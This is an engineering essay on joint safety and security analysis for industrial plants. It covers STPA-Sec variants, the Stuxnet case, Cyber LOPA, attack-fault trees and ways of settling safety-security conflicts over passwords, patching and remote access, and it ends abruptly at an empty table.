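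Young and Leveson want analysts to consider attackers after they understand which disruptions would lead to serious losses. SAFE, a method by Procter and colleagues, goes further and leaves out causes almost entirely. As Liew and colleagues describe it, analysts consider seven kinds of erroneous input each component might receive, whether from a fault or an attack. The reasoning is that a controller gets the same corrupted message from a damaged cable as from an intruder.

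Liew and colleagues accept that the effect is the same whatever the cause, but object that knowing the cause can save money. If nobody could realistically tamper with a cable, fitting a more reliable one may be cheaper than making an old controller filter out forged messages.

Analysts can therefore put off asking who might attack, but only until they choose protections. It is less clear whether they can put it off at all when a component may itself act strategically.

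### Stuxnet and false measurements

Stuxnet, which became public in 2010, was malware that sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant. Young and Leveson use it to illustrate a wrong process model. In their brief account, the controller's model showed the centrifuges spinning more slowly than they were, so the controller sent a command to speed up when they were already at full speed, which damaged them.

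According to Symantec's analysis of the code, Stuxnet overrode the plant's normal control program and changed the motors' speed with its own instructions on the controller. These instructions raised the motors' supply frequency to 1,410 Hz, well above its normal value, and at another time lowered it to 2 Hz. The speed changes were therefore not caused by the normal program responding to a false measurement.

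Stuxnet also falsified measurements, most clearly in another part of the attack. Ralph Langner, a German specialist in control-system security, found that an older part of the code closed valves to raise the pressure in the centrifuges. It first recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings, which it then replayed in a loop. The normal control program kept running on these false inputs, and the operators' screens showed nothing wrong.

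An engineer who used the case as a model and took Young and Leveson's version literally would protect the speed measurements and might leave the controller open to reprogramming. The speed attack belongs in the tank table's row for the controller's program, and the replayed readings belong in the row for the path from the sensor. Both could also keep an operator from stepping in.

Checking how fast the level rises could give the tank some protection against a simple replay. While the inlet valve is open and the pump is off, the level should rise by 500 litres a minute, so a reading that stays near 6,000 litres is suspicious. An attacker could fake a steady rise, but would have to know the tank and the flow rate. The float switch is better protection because it does not depend on the readings.

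*A Systems Theoretic Approach* applies a framework based on the same theory to Stuxnet and points out that a plant can be vulnerable even without a direct connection to the outside world. This analysis is a weak test of the framework because the analysts already knew how the attack had worked.

### Attack paths, confidentiality and priorities

Christoph Schmittner and colleagues ran into difficulties in 2016 when they used STPA-Sec on the battery management system of a hybrid car. According to the summary in *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (Yu et al., 2021), they objected that the method gave too little guidance on finding deliberate scenarios, left out data exchanges that were not directly part of controlling the process, and could not cover properties such as confidentiality.

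These gaps matter in the tank example. The scenario "an intruder sends 'open' commands straight to the valve" is useful, but it leaves out how the intruder got onto the network, which a security engineer needs to know to decide where to put a firewall. If the controller also sends a daily record of solvent use to the company's head office, a competitor could use that record to estimate production. The record may never appear in the control diagram because no command depends on it.

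Schmittner and colleagues' own remedy was to add security prompts to the control loop, such as "tampered feedback" and "intentional congestion of feedback path". Liew and colleagues use these prompts in the diagram underlying the tank's table. The prompts help analysts think of deliberate causes, but they apply only to the control loop, so they don't add the daily record to the analysis.

STPA-SafeSec, which Friedberg and colleagues published in 2017, connects the abstract control loop to real equipment. Analysts draw a second diagram of the network devices and cables, and mark which safety and security constraints an attack on each one could violate. In the tank example, one network switch might carry the sensor readings and the valve commands, so it would appear in several scenarios and be a good place for a closer security analysis. Liew and colleagues object that it is unclear how the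 method defines its threats or their likelihoods, and that it covers attacks on integrity and availability but not confidentiality.

SE-STPA reintroduces attackers to the analysis. In *A rigorous tool-supported methodology for assuring the security and safety*, Howard (2019) follows the analysis of control actions with a step for describing possible adversaries. In a case study of drones, these include states, activist groups, curious individuals and people who cause harm unintentionally. Howard seems to have added this step as a result of experience. Howard first analysed a smart electricity meter without it, then added profiles of a fraudulent customer and an insider when reviewing the problems with the security analysis. This counts against the idea that an insider needs no separate attention.

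Howard also uses Event-B, a mathematical notation for describing what can happen in a system and proving that certain rules always hold. *A formal methodology, based on STPA and leveraging Event-B* presents the combination of STPA and Event-B for critical infrastructure. For the tank, a rule might be that the controller never sends "open" while its recorded level is above 9,000 litres. The proof would fail if the operator could raise the limit without restriction, and the engineers would have to change the design. But the rule covers only the recorded level, so it would still hold if someone falsified the reading and the tank overflowed. Howard notes that engineers need expertise in formal methods for this work.

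Yu and colleagues' extension, STPA-DFSec, replaces the control diagram with a diagram of how data flows. Analysts break each component into functions such as "encrypt data" or "receive data", and consider what happens if each function does not run, runs in a harmful way or takes too long. They would include the tank's daily record because someone sends it and someone else receives it. However, the diagram shows less about what the data is for. Yu et al. therefore recommend the original STPA-Sec to people who decide what a system should do, and STPA-DFSec to people who design its technical structure.

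None of this determines which scenarios to deal with first. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking results by the losses they lead to. That helps put an overflow ahead of a dry pump, but it can't separate the seven rows of the tank's table, which all lead to the same overflow. Yu et al. acknowledge that STPA-based methods lack a way to evaluate the scenarios they produce. One research group addressed this for a train's braking system by using another method to rate the likelihood and severity of scenarios from an extended STPA-Sec.

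### Comparisons with other methods

Leveson and Thomas write in their STPA handbook that in every comparison with older methods such as HAZOP and fault trees, analysts using STPA found all the scenarios the others found and many more, with much less time and effort. In some of these comparisons, the system had already had an accident the analysts weren't told about, and only those using STPA found its cause. This is a good kind of test because the answer is known. But the handbook gives no figures and refers readers to presentations at MIT's own workshops for details. The comparisons also concern safety, so they don't show how well STPA-Sec works for finding attacks.

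In 2014, Young and Leveson announced a formal comparison of STPA-Sec with red teams, who attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The red teams were to use conventional techniques such as attack trees, and the study was due to finish by that spring. The results do not seem to have appeared in print. Five years later, Howard still listed a direct comparison of SE-STPA with other joint methods as future work.

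The most useful published numbers come from a small study of an autonomous boat, a three-metre model of a planned cargo ship. After analysing the boat with STPA and STPA-Sec, Torkildson, Li and Johnsen (2019, *Improving Security and Safety Co-analysis of STPA*) combined STPA-Sec with five other threat-modelling methods and counted the additional threats each one revealed.

| Method added to STPA-Sec | Additional threats | What they concerned |
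| --- | --- | --- |
| Data-flow diagram | 5 | Mostly missing encryption between components |
| Misuse cases, which describe how someone could abuse a function | 2 | Data flow and encryption |
| Attack tree | 1 | Tampering with the Wi-Fi network |
| Business process diagram | 1 | A malicious operator who installs a keylogger |
| Model of social interactions (STS-ml) | 0 | |

The result supports Schmittner and colleagues' objection. Torkildson and colleagues had included "loss of information" among the losses at the start, but their STPA-Sec analysis missed several ways for information to leak. Encryption had seemed irrelevant to steering the boat. The analysts also overlooked the malicious operator, which is a problem for Young and Leveson because the operator was an insider.

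The numbers don't mean much. The study covers one boat, and the researchers had already examined it at least once, so they might have found some new threats with any method. The researchers also didn't rate how serious the additional threats were.

Torkildson and colleagues then asked whether the security analysis should come first. When they began with a data-flow diagram, they included links such as the boat's 4G connection, which they could easily have left out of a control diagram. They identified four groups of communications that needed encryption, such as those between the cameras and the controllers, and concluded that starting with security reveals more safety risks. That may be true, but the earlier analysis had put safety first and had not used a data-flow diagram, so the improvement could have come from the diagram alone.

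Yu et al. compared their data-flow version of STPA-Sec with the original on a digital car key, a phone that locks and unlocks a car over Bluetooth. The two analyses differed mostly in their level of detail. The original had the scenario "the smartphone's software is modified maliciously", while the data-flow version had three separate scenarios: someone bypasses the encryption, replaces the key or changes the algorithm. Conversely, one weakness in the encryption function could affect several commands, including registering the phone and unlocking the doors.

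The STPA-Sec analysis of the car key also included an eavesdropper who steals the user's password, so the method can deal with confidentiality when the secret travels with a command. The list of vulnerabilities that both analyses started from helped, though, because it already included leaks of sensitive information. On the boat, the analysts had to discover for themselves which data flows mattered.

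Many other publications demonstrate STPA-Sec on a single system. In *A STPA-Sec Case Study* (2020), for example, two cadets at the US Air Force Academy spent a semester deriving security requirements for a small drone, with help from their instructor and experienced operators. This is encouraging evidence that beginners can use the method, but no second team used a different method for comparison, so the study can't show that STPA-Sec is better.

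Organisations have adopted STPA-Sec. The US Air Force made a modified version the basic method for its new cyber defence teams, according to Sustainability Leaders Network's *William Young*. MIT's *FAQ Standards* (2024) lists an aviation security document that covers STPA-Sec and a British code of practice that recommends STPA for both safety and security. Researchers have also tried STPA on AI systems.

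In March 2025, SAE International published J3307, the first STPA standard for all industries. MIT STAMP Workshop's *The First Cross-Industry STPA Standard* (2025) explains that J3307 sets out what an analysis must contain, while a companion document, J3187, describes how to do it. J3307 also has an appendix on estimating risk. An assessor can now check whether a company has carried out each step and produced the expected results, but still cannot establish that the list of scenarios is complete, which Young and Leveson accept is impossible to prove.

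For a plant or a car, it would be sensible to use STPA-Sec to find the dangerous commands, a data-flow diagram to find the information that the control loops leave out, and a TARA or an IEC 62443 assessment to work out how an attacker could get in. Designers could add the float switch after the STPA-Sec analysis, before anyone had drawn an attack path.

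## Putting deliberate attacks into risk figures

An STPA-Sec analysis may lead engineers to fit a float switch to a tank, but they need another method to work out how reliable the switch must be. Safety standards depend on such figures, since a company cannot choose between SIL 2 and SIL 3 without them.

Stoelinga, Kolb and colleagues argue in *The marriage between safety and cybersecurity* that records of past attacks are of little value, because hackers keep changing their targets and strategies.

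Attackers also look for the easiest way in, which affects how analysts should combine probabilities. Suppose an intruder could enter the reactor's control system through the historian, with a 5% chance of success, or through a supplier's remote connection, with a 2% chance. If these were two independent faults, the chance of at least one occurring would be

0.05 + 0.02 − 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.069.

Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues (2021) explain in *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* that when something can go wrong in several ways, safety analysts calculate the total probability, while security analysts take the highest single one. An attacker with time for only one attempt, for example, would choose the historian and succeed with probability 0.05. If the company removes the supplier's connection, the total probability falls from 0.069 to 0.05, but an attacker who would have used the historian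 anyway is just as likely to get in.

### What one intrusion does to the reactor's figures

A larger error comes from multiplying the layers' failure probabilities, as the safety team did in the reactor's LOPA, when one intrusion can defeat several layers. Suppose it disables the control loop, the alarm and the automatic shutdown. Only the relief valve remains, and it fails 1 time in 100. If such intrusions happen *f* times a year, the company can stay within its limit of 5 ruptures in 10 million years only if

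*f* × 0.01 ≤ 5 × 10⁻⁷, so *f* ≤ 5 × 10⁻⁵ per year,

or once in 20,000 years. Even this is generous, because accidental failures already use up the whole limit when the shutdown fails 5 times in 1,000. With a shutdown twice as reliable, half the limit would be free for attacks, and the company could accept one such intrusion in 40,000 years.

No one can support a figure like that with data. Even if intrusions arrived at a constant rate, engineers would need about 60,000 plant-years without one to be 95% confident that the rate was below once in 20,000 years. That would take 1,000 similar reactors running for 60 years, during which attackers' tools would change many times. The reactors would also have to be equally attractive targets, and a small solvent plant is less attractive than Petro Rabigh.

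The requirement becomes much easier to meet if the intruder cannot reach one of the other layers. The pressure switch in the table, for example, has no software and closes its own valve in the feed line. It fails 1 time in 100.

| Layers the intruder cannot reach | Chance of a rupture per intrusion | Highest tolerable rate of intrusions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relief valve | 1 in 100 | Once in 20,000 years |
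| Relief valve and an alarm with its own sensor and electronics | 1 in 1,000 | Once in 2,000 years |
| Relief valve and pressure switch | 1 in 10,000 | Once in 200 years |
| Relief valve and isolated shutdown | 1 in 20,000 | Once in 100 years |
| Relief valve, isolated shutdown and separate alarm | 1 in 200,000 | Once in 10 years |

Every probability in the middle column comes from ordinary equipment and operator failures, for which engineers have at least some records. The right-hand column is still hard to check, but a plant manager can sensibly judge whether serious intrusions happen less than once a century, which nobody could do for a period of 20,000 years.

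The isolation has to be real, though. If a badly configured firewall lets 1 intrusion in 20 through to the shutdown, the chance of a rupture per intrusion is

0.01 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.005) ≈ 0.00055,

and the tolerable rate falls from once in 100 years to about once in 1,100. The pressure switch has an advantage here because it has no firewall to configure.

### Cyber LOPA: attack terms in the LOPA sheet

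Tantawy, Abdelwahed and Erradi developed *Cyber LOPA* to put attacks into the calculation itself. They accept that accidental failures of the control system and the safety system are independent, because plants keep the two systems' sensors, computers and valves apart. The exception is the data link between them, which an attacker can use to get from one system to the other. The method uses four probabilities:

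- *a*: an attacker compromises the control system directly
- *s*: an attacker compromises the safety system directly
- *b*: an attacker in the control system gets from there into the safety system
- *r*: an attacker in the safety system gets from there into the control system

The probability that an attacker compromises both systems is then

P(both) = *a*(*s* + *b*) + *sr* − *as*(*b* + *r*).

Without a link, *b* and *r* are zero and the formula reduces to *a* times *s*. In the case study, *a* is 0.033, *s* is 0.003, *b* is 0.0426 and *r* is 0.2813, so the formula gives 0.0023. Treating the two systems as independent and multiplying their separate probabilities of compromise would give 0.00015, about one-sixteenth as much.

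The expected number of accidents per year is

F = P(S,B) × (λ₁L₁ + … + λₙLₙ + λ_c L_B) + λ_p × P(S) × L_B.

P(S) is the probability that the safety system fails, by accident or through an attack, and P(S,B) is the probability that the safety and control systems both fail. Each λ is the yearly frequency of an event that could start an accident. λ_c is for attacks and λ_p is for accidental failures of the control system. Each L is the probability that the other layers of protection fail. Engineers choose a safety system that keeps F below the tolerable level.

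The case study concerns a stirred chemical reactor on a testbed at Qatar University. The hazard is an overflow, which the company tolerates once in a million years. With the study's figures, the highest acceptable probability *p* that the safety system fails by accident is

*p* ≤ [1 − 148.68*s* − 7.6*b*(1 − *s*)] ÷ [117(1 − *s*) − 7.6*b*(1 − *s*)].

The table shows the required risk reduction factor, 1/*p*. The last two rows use the same formula with attack probabilities slightly higher than the study's design point.

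| Case | *s* | *b* | Required factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary LOPA, no attacks | – | – | 113 |
| Perfectly secure safety system | 0 | 0 | 117 |
| Design point | 0.003 | 0.0426 | About 500 |
| First detailed design | 0.004 | 0.03 | 643 |
| Direct attack slightly easier than at the design point | 0.004 | 0.0426 | About 1,400 |
| Direct attack easier still | 0.005 | 0.0426 | None is high enough |

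The first detailed design achieved a factor of only 600, so the engineers in the example had to improve it to 650.

Reliable hardware can make up for weak security only to a limited extent. If direct attacks on the safety system succeed more than about 1 time in 149, no safety system meets the target, however reliable its parts are. The result is also sensitive to small changes in *s*. In the table, raising *s* from 3 to 4 in 1,000 moves the requirement from SIL 2 to SIL 3, and raising it to 5 in 1,000 makes the target impossible. *Cyber LOPA* reports a change of about 15% in the required factor for each 0.001 when the attack probabilities are small, and advises engineers to stay well away from the limit. Near the design point, the change is much larger.

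The attack probabilities are not reliable enough for that use. Tantawy and colleagues derived *a* and *r* from attack trees, using their own penetration tests and the US National Vulnerability Database. They gave the individual steps round values, such as 0.1 for guessing a password and 0.5 for knowing the communication protocol. They chose *s* as a "reasonable" target because the safety system exists only as a design at that stage of a project and cannot be tested. They concede that researchers have no agreed data for such probabilities and offer the figures as an illustration. For λ_c, they used one attack in 100 years. They suggest estimating the rate of insider attacks from the number of employees with access to each network, but consider an accurate rate for outsiders impossible.

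One term in the equation also looks too small. The paper defines λ_c as the frequency of successful attacks, and its LOPA sheet gives the control system no credit as a protection after one. Yet the equation multiplies λ_c by the probability that both systems fail, as if the control system might still be working. With the study's own figures, the safety system would be out of action in about 7% of the cases where an attacker had already taken the control system. The other layers fail 1 time in 1,000, so attacks would cause

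0.01 × 0.001 × 0.07 = 7 × 10⁻⁷ overflows a year.

That is 70% of everything the company tolerates, and about 25 times what the equation gives for this term.

### Attack-fault trees: failures and attack steps under the same gates

A fault tree starts from an accident and works down to the component failures that could cause it. An attack tree breaks an attack down into steps in the same way. Kumar and Stoelinga combined the two in *Quantitative Security and Safety Analysis with Attack-Fault Trees* (2017), which used simulation to find, for example, the most likely attack within a given time or budget.

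Each event in the tree has the value 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. The simplest trees have two kinds of gate:

AND(*u*, *v*) = *uv*

OR(*u*, *v*) = *u* + *v* − *uv*

The event above an AND gate occurs only if all of the gate's inputs occur, while the event above an OR gate occurs if at least one does. For the reactor, an AND gate under "vessel ruptures" would join four events: the pressure rises, the alarm fails, the shutdown fails and the relief valve fails. An OR gate under each of the first three would join an accidental failure and the same intrusion. Drawing the intrusion once, with a line to each OR gate, shows that those three events are not independent.

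Attack and failure can then have different measures. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg (2024), in *Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes*, gives each component failure a probability and each attack step a cost. A step always succeeds once the attacker has paid for it. (An analyst can model an uncertain step by adding a chance event that must also occur.) An attacker's strategy σ is a rule for choosing steps after seeing which components have failed. If *x* lists the failures and φ is 1 when the accident happens, the two results are

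P(σ) = probability that φ(*x*, σ(*x*)) = 1

C(σ) = highest total cost of the steps in σ(*x*), over all *x*.

The analyst looks for the strategies that no other strategy beats on both probability and cost, a set called the Pareto front. For the reactor, this set has two points. An attacker who spends nothing leaves the chance of a rupture at about 5 in 10 million a year, and one who pays for the intrusion raises it to 1 in 100. The company doesn't need to estimate how often an attacker will pay for the intrusion.

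A small example from the paper shows why it matters what the attacker can observe. A system has two components, and losing either one stops it. A component is lost only if it has a fault, which has probability 0.5, and the attacker spends 10 on attacking it. An attacker who can't see the faults can spend 10 for a 50% chance of success or 20 for a 75% chance. An attacker who can see them has a 75% chance while spending at most 10, by attacking only a component that already has a fault. Engineers who publish a plant's maintenance status on a network might therefore halve the cost of an attack.

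The main case study models a possible oil pipeline leak, using trees adapted from earlier work. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg measured cost as the expected number of days an attack takes. Of more than two billion possible strategies, only four are on the Pareto front, meaning that no other strategy does better on one measure without doing worse on another.

| Attack time in days | Probability of a leak |
| --- | --- |
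| 0 | 0.0021 |
| 346 | 0.004 |
| 541 | 0.0538 |
| 546 | 1 |

Almost a year of work by the attacker barely doubles the probability of a leak, but the last five days raise it from about 5% to certainty. A defender would want to know which steps separate the last two strategies, because slowing those steps could be a cheap way to reduce the risk.

The last row shows certainty only because the method assumes that a step succeeds once the attacker has spent the effort it requires. The failure probabilities also cover one year, whereas the decisive attack takes eighteen months. The attack times come from the earlier pipeline models, which gave each step a rate. The method doesn't require an estimate of how often attackers will try, but it still requires an estimate of how much effort each step takes.

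Jablonski, Wang and colleagues (2019) had even less data for *An Attack-Fault Tree Analysis of a Movable Railroad Bridge*. They applied Kumar and Stoelinga's model to a swing bridge, which turns to let ships pass. Historical data existed for accidental damage. Water washing away the riverbed around the supports, for example, caused 60% of complete bridge failures in the United States between 1950 and 1990. But no one had reported a cyber attack on a movable bridge, so they gave each attack step a cost and a chance of detection, and set its chance of success according to a profile of the attacker's skills. They ran the model with no detection and again with high detection rates. Such comparisons can help an owner decide whether monitoring is worthwhile, even when the absolute probabilities mean little.

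*Parametric analyses of attack fault trees* (2019) treats time and cost as variables and calculates which combinations would make an attack possible. A system's owner can then ask whether any likely attacker has that much time and money.

### One number, a rating or no probability at all

Stoelinga and colleagues consider reliable numbers indispensable for decisions, though they doubt the value of past attack data. They argue that people have poor intuitions about risk and that companies need a way to tell which countermeasures are worth their cost. They propose combining recorded facts with expert judgement in frameworks that track uncertainty, and modelling attacker and defender as players in a game.

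Another reason to estimate the probability of attacks is that leaving them out of a LOPA sheet amounts to assuming that probability is zero. A rough estimate may well be closer to the truth.

Hänninen, Hansson and colleagues (2018), in *Inadequate risk analysis might jeopardize the functional safety of modern systems*, rated hazards from attacks on the existing safety scale, alongside accidental ones. They studied vehicles that carry material in an underground mine, some of which an operator can drive remotely from the surface. When they added sabotage and intruders to the hazard analysis required by IEC 62061, they found hazards the usual analysis had missed. They gave these SILs like all the others, so they could rank all the hazards together while staying within the standard. However, the ranking depends partly on how often a hazardous event is likely to occur, which nobody knows for an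 attack. Hänninen and colleagues also recommend recording which hazards come from attacks, so that engineers can take countermeasures from security standards where necessary.

Steiner and Liggesmeyer keep the two kinds of evidence separate by giving component failures probabilities and attacks ratings such as low, medium or high in their trees. For the reactor, an analyst would list the combination "intrusion and relief valve failure" with a probability of 1 in 100 for the valve and perhaps a rating of "low" for the intrusion. This is more honest than assigning the intrusion a probability of 0.0001, and car makers do something similar with attack-feasibility scores. But nobody can multiply "low" by 1 in 100 and compare the result with 5 in 10 million, so a rating can help rank the combinations but cannot establish that the risk is tolerable.

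Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg also objects to merging safety and security into a single measure, because it hides the differences between them. Kolb and colleagues note that treating attacks and failures alike lets engineers keep their existing tools but prevents them from studying trade-offs between the two. None of the fourteen methods they surveyed had introduced a measure of how safety and security affect each other. *Safety and Security Risk Mitigation in Satellite Missions via Attack-Fault-Defense Trees* (2025) still describes the same gap.

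Other engineers assume that the attack succeeds and design for the consequences. The first assessment of cyber risk in a process plant already works this way, and so, in effect, does STPA. For the reactor, this means using only the middle column of the isolation table. The company could require that no single intrusion have more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of rupturing the vessel. The isolated shutdown and the pressure switch would both meet this requirement. The 1 in 10,000 limit is a choice, just as the tolerable accident rate is, but managers can debate it without having to guess how often attacks will occur.

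This seems the best basis for designing the protection. But it treats an attack that needs two years and a team of specialists the same as one that needs a stolen password. A company with fifty plants and money to improve five this year needs to know the difference, and even rough attack times from an attack-fault tree are useful for that. The case for a combined accident rate is weaker. In the Cyber LOPA example, a change of 2 in 1,000 in a guessed probability decides whether the plant can be safe at all, and an assessor who sees only the final SIL could easily mistake it for a measured result. If a company calculates a combined rate, it should keep the attack estimates in separate rows of the LOPA sheet, with the date and the name of whoever made them.

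## Finding and settling conflicts between safety and security measures

An alarm on the key switch of the reactor's safety controller helps both safety and security. A rule that locks the operators' screens after five wrong passwords keeps out intruders, but may stop an operator from cutting the feed while the pressure rises.

PERA quotes a definition from the draft of IEC TS 63069, under which a conflict keeps a system from its required performance because safety and security measures "are not coordinated". The reference to performance is useful because anyone reporting a conflict must then name what the system will fail to do, such as close the feed valve within five seconds. But the definition is too narrow in blaming poor coordination, since two teams that talk every day can still have opposite requirements for the same door.

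*A survey of approaches combining safety and security for industrial control systems* (Kriaa, Pietre-Cambacedes and colleagues, 2015) identified four relations between safety and security, one of which is opposition. The examples here are from the reactor.

| Relation | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conditional dependency | One property requires the other | The shutdown is dependable only if intruders cannot rewrite its program |
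| Mutual reinforcement | A measure for one also helps the other | A log of program changes reveals both mistakes and tampering |
| Antagonism | Measures or requirements conflict | A screen lock stops password guessers and may stop an operator |
| Independence | Neither affects the other | Heat insulation on the vessel and a password on the historian |

Kolb and colleagues show what antagonism means in logic, using a door that people must be able to open in a fire and burglars must not. Let *d* be 1 if the door is open and 0 if it is shut, *f* be 1 during a fire, and *b* be 1 during a burglary. The two requirements are

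*f* = 1 ⇒ *d* = 1

*b* = 1 ⇒ *d* = 0.

If a fire and a burglary happen at the same time (*f* = *b* = 1), the door has to be both open and shut. The requirements are therefore compatible only if the two events never coincide, which Kolb and colleagues call unrealistic. A burglar can also cause this conflict deliberately by setting off the fire alarm to release the lock.

The contradiction disappears if *d* becomes two variables, one for getting out and one for getting in. A door with a push bar on the inside and a lock on the outside meets both requirements. A smaller conflict remains because firefighters still have to get in, but a key in a guarded box would ease it. Many conflicts in plants and machines have a similar solution. Engineers look for the one thing that both teams want to set differently, and check whether they can separate it by person, direction, time or type of command.

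### Doors and passwords

If the lock is electric, the teams must also decide what it does when the power fails. The safety engineer wants it to release so that nobody is trapped, and the security engineer wants it to hold because an intruder can cut the power. A mechanical push bar lets people inside leave even if the lock holds against people outside.

The documentation for PLCnext, a family of industrial controllers, uses "fail-secure" for a state that protects the control system, by analogy with "fail-safe". The plant's operator has to define that state according to the risk. For the reactor, fail-safe might mean a closed feed valve, and fail-secure might mean a disconnected network. Both are possible at once, as long as the pressure display still works without the network.

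Passwords cause conflicts over how quickly operators can act as well as who has access. Suppose the pressure alarm gives the operator two minutes before the automatic shutdown, and the security engineer wants the screen to lock for 15 minutes after five wrong passwords. An operator who keeps mistyping under stress could lose the whole two minutes, and an intruder could enter wrong passwords to lock the operators out. In *Secure-by-design through Integrated Security, Safety and Human Factors*, Thron, Ki-Aries and colleagues make the general point that strong authentication can add to people's mental load and delay urgent safety actions.

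Not every command needs a password, however. The operator could stop the feed with a hard-wired button, but have to log in to restart it, raise a limit or bypass a sensor. Under IEC 62443, people who work as a group, such as a control-room shift, can share an identity, and identification should not hinder local emergency actions. The locked control-room door then provides part of the protection that a password would. For rarer emergencies, such as an urgent change to the safety program at night, the company could keep a single-use password in a sealed envelope and have an alarm sound whenever someone uses it.

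### Encryption delays and software patches

On the blade machine, the blade must stop within one second of the cover rising. Suppose the brake takes 0.8 seconds and the switch and controller take 0.1. That leaves 0.1 seconds for the message between the switch and controller. If they set up a new encrypted connection for each message and this takes 0.3 seconds, the blade stops too late.

They could instead set up the connection when the machine starts and add a short authentication code to each message, which might take 0.005 seconds. They don't have to encrypt the message, since the cover's position isn't secret. The code protects against forged messages, which was the security engineer's concern, and keeps within the safety engineer's one-second limit. People can also cause delays. *Cyber Security Advisory* (2025), a UK government publication, warns that encryption can increase users' workload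 and can reduce performance if engineers choose an unsuitable algorithm.

Patching involves longer delays. When a manufacturer publishes a fix for the reactor's safety controller, the security engineer wants it installed within days, before attackers exploit the weakness. The safety engineer has validated the old software and wants to test the new version while the plant is stopped, but the next planned stop is eight months away.

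Installing a patch untested and delaying it can both leave the shutdown unable to work. If an untested patch has a 1 in 100 chance of disabling the shutdown unnoticed, the probability of failure on demand rises from 0.005 to about 0.015. A 1 in 100 chance that an intruder has disabled it has the same effect. Installing a patch quickly is therefore not necessarily safer, even for someone who cares only about attacks.

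The plant can gain time by blocking the vulnerable network service at the firewall and keeping the controller's key switch in the "run" position. Meanwhile, engineers can test the patch on a spare controller with simulated sensors, which may take days instead of months. A better design would also put network communication on a separate module, so that most patches leave the validated safety program unchanged. This separation is effective only if the module cannot alter that program.

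### Remote diagnosis and unwanted shutdowns

When a safety controller reports a fault, the safety engineer wants the manufacturer's specialist to examine it quickly, perhaps from another country. The security engineer wants no outside connection to the controller, because attackers could use one. Channel Post MEA's *21.5% of Organizations Experienced an ICS/OT Cyber Incident in Past Year* reports that half of the industrial incidents in a 2025 survey began with unauthorised external access. SANS, the training company that ran the survey, found that only 13% of organisations had advanced controls on remote access, such as recording sessions or approving them in real time.

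Often the specialist only needs to see data. A one-way link can send it out, and the specialist can telephone instructions to a technician at the plant. If the specialist must send commands, an operator can connect the cable for one recorded session and disconnect it afterwards.

Even a temporary connection gives an attacker an opportunity, and the attacker may be able to trigger the connection. Podder, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Graph*, studied how the prescribed response to a fault can create a new attack path, for example by putting equipment in maintenance mode or opening a diagnostic connection. They modelled a simulated chemical plant with an attack graph, a fault tree and an event tree, which is a diagram of the safety responses that follow a fault. With only the attack graph and fault tree, the model had no path by which an attacker could reach the critical failure.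 When they added the event tree, a planning program found one, and they confirmed each step on a test bench.

The contrast results partly from how the models were built, because a model without safety responses cannot contain a path through one. The analysis also assumes that the attacker is already in the office network. But it gives plant managers a practical reason to check for an intrusion after an unexplained fault, before they open a diagnostic connection.

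The safest response to many faults is to stop, so anyone who can imitate such a fault can stop the plant. For instance, the blade's controller should stop the blade if valid messages cease, but this means that someone who floods the network will also stop the machine. This may only interrupt production, but in other systems stopping is itself dangerous, as when a car brakes on a motorway. *Cyber Security Advisory* gives a railway example: shutting down a service under attack also deprives signallers and drivers of information they need for safety.

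The engineers could fit the reactor with three pressure sensors and decide how many must report high pressure before the feed valve closes. Suppose each sensor independently fails to report high pressure 1 time in 100.

| Sensors needed for a shutdown | Sensors an attacker must falsify to cause one | Sensors an attacker must suppress to prevent one | Chance that accidental failures prevent one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
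| Any 1 of 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 in 1 million |
| Any 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 | About 3 in 10,000 |
| All 3 | 3 | 1 | About 3 in 100 |

Requiring two of the three sensors to agree before a shutdown is a sensible compromise. Requiring all three would make false shutdowns hardest to cause, but an attacker could then prevent a real one by suppressing a single sensor. The sensors also need separate connections, since an intruder who controls a switch that all three share can falsify all their readings. After a shutdown, someone should find the cause before restarting, or an attacker who triggered it can do so again.

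### Running a plant by hand

Engineers often settle these conflicts by assuming that operators can take over. They reason that the plant can cut its network links during an attack because operators can run the process by hand for a while.

Few plants can be sure that they could keep running safely by hand without central control. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a SANS survey, published in November 2026, that asked 696 industrial security practitioners whether critical processes could sustain safe production this way for more than 48 hours. Only 15% said they were fully capable and 34% partially capable, while 40% didn't know.

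In a separate survey of senior security executives, everyone who answered expected production to continue if the company's office IT were fully compromised. Of these, 38% thought it could continue indefinitely on isolated control systems, and 62% temporarily on manual controls.

The contrast is weaker than it looks. In *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?*, Hinton (2026) notes that the two surveys asked different questions and that SANS didn't give the number of executives. A plant that loses its office computers may still have its control system, and "temporarily" may mean less than 48 hours. The practitioners' question was about production, so a plant whose staff answered "don't know" may still be able to stop safely.

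However, the executives' confidence is based on little testing. According to Hinton, 29% of organisations test their resilience plans at least once a year and 16% have never formally tested them. Executives reported that 83% of programmes require IT security staff to attend incident drills, but only 58% require plant managers and frontline operators, who would have to operate the valves by hand. And 48 hours may not be enough, since 31% of ransomware incidents in the survey stopped a facility or system for eight to 30 days. Manual operation should count as resolving a conflict only if the operators have practised it for as long as the plant would need it.

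### A procedure for finding and recording conflicts

The teams can look for conflicts at the exchange points they have already scheduled, and again whenever someone proposes a new measure. One workable procedure is:

1. List each team's measures, with what each one changes: who can act, how long an action takes, what connects to what, and what happens if the power, the network or a password fails.
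2. Compare each security measure with each safety requirement, and check whether the system still meets the requirement.
3. Add up the effects of all the measures that act on the same function.
4. Ask how an attacker could use each safety response, including false alarms, emergency access and maintenance modes.
5. Look for a way to separate what the two teams want. If there is none, choose a compromise and record it.

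The comparison in step 2 is manageable for a small system, since eight security requirements and 23 safety requirements make 184 pairs. Software can do some of this work. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) describes an earlier method that automatically detects conflicts between pairs of constraints. The method combines STPA with NIST SP 800-30, a US guide to security risk assessment.

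Step 3 is needed because comparing measures in pairs can miss a conflict. Suppose three security measures each add 0.04 seconds to the blade's stop message, which has 0.1 seconds to spare. Any two add 0.08 seconds, which fits, but all three add 0.12 seconds, and the blade stops too late.

For the patching conflict, the record might look like this:

| Entry | Content |
| --- | --- |
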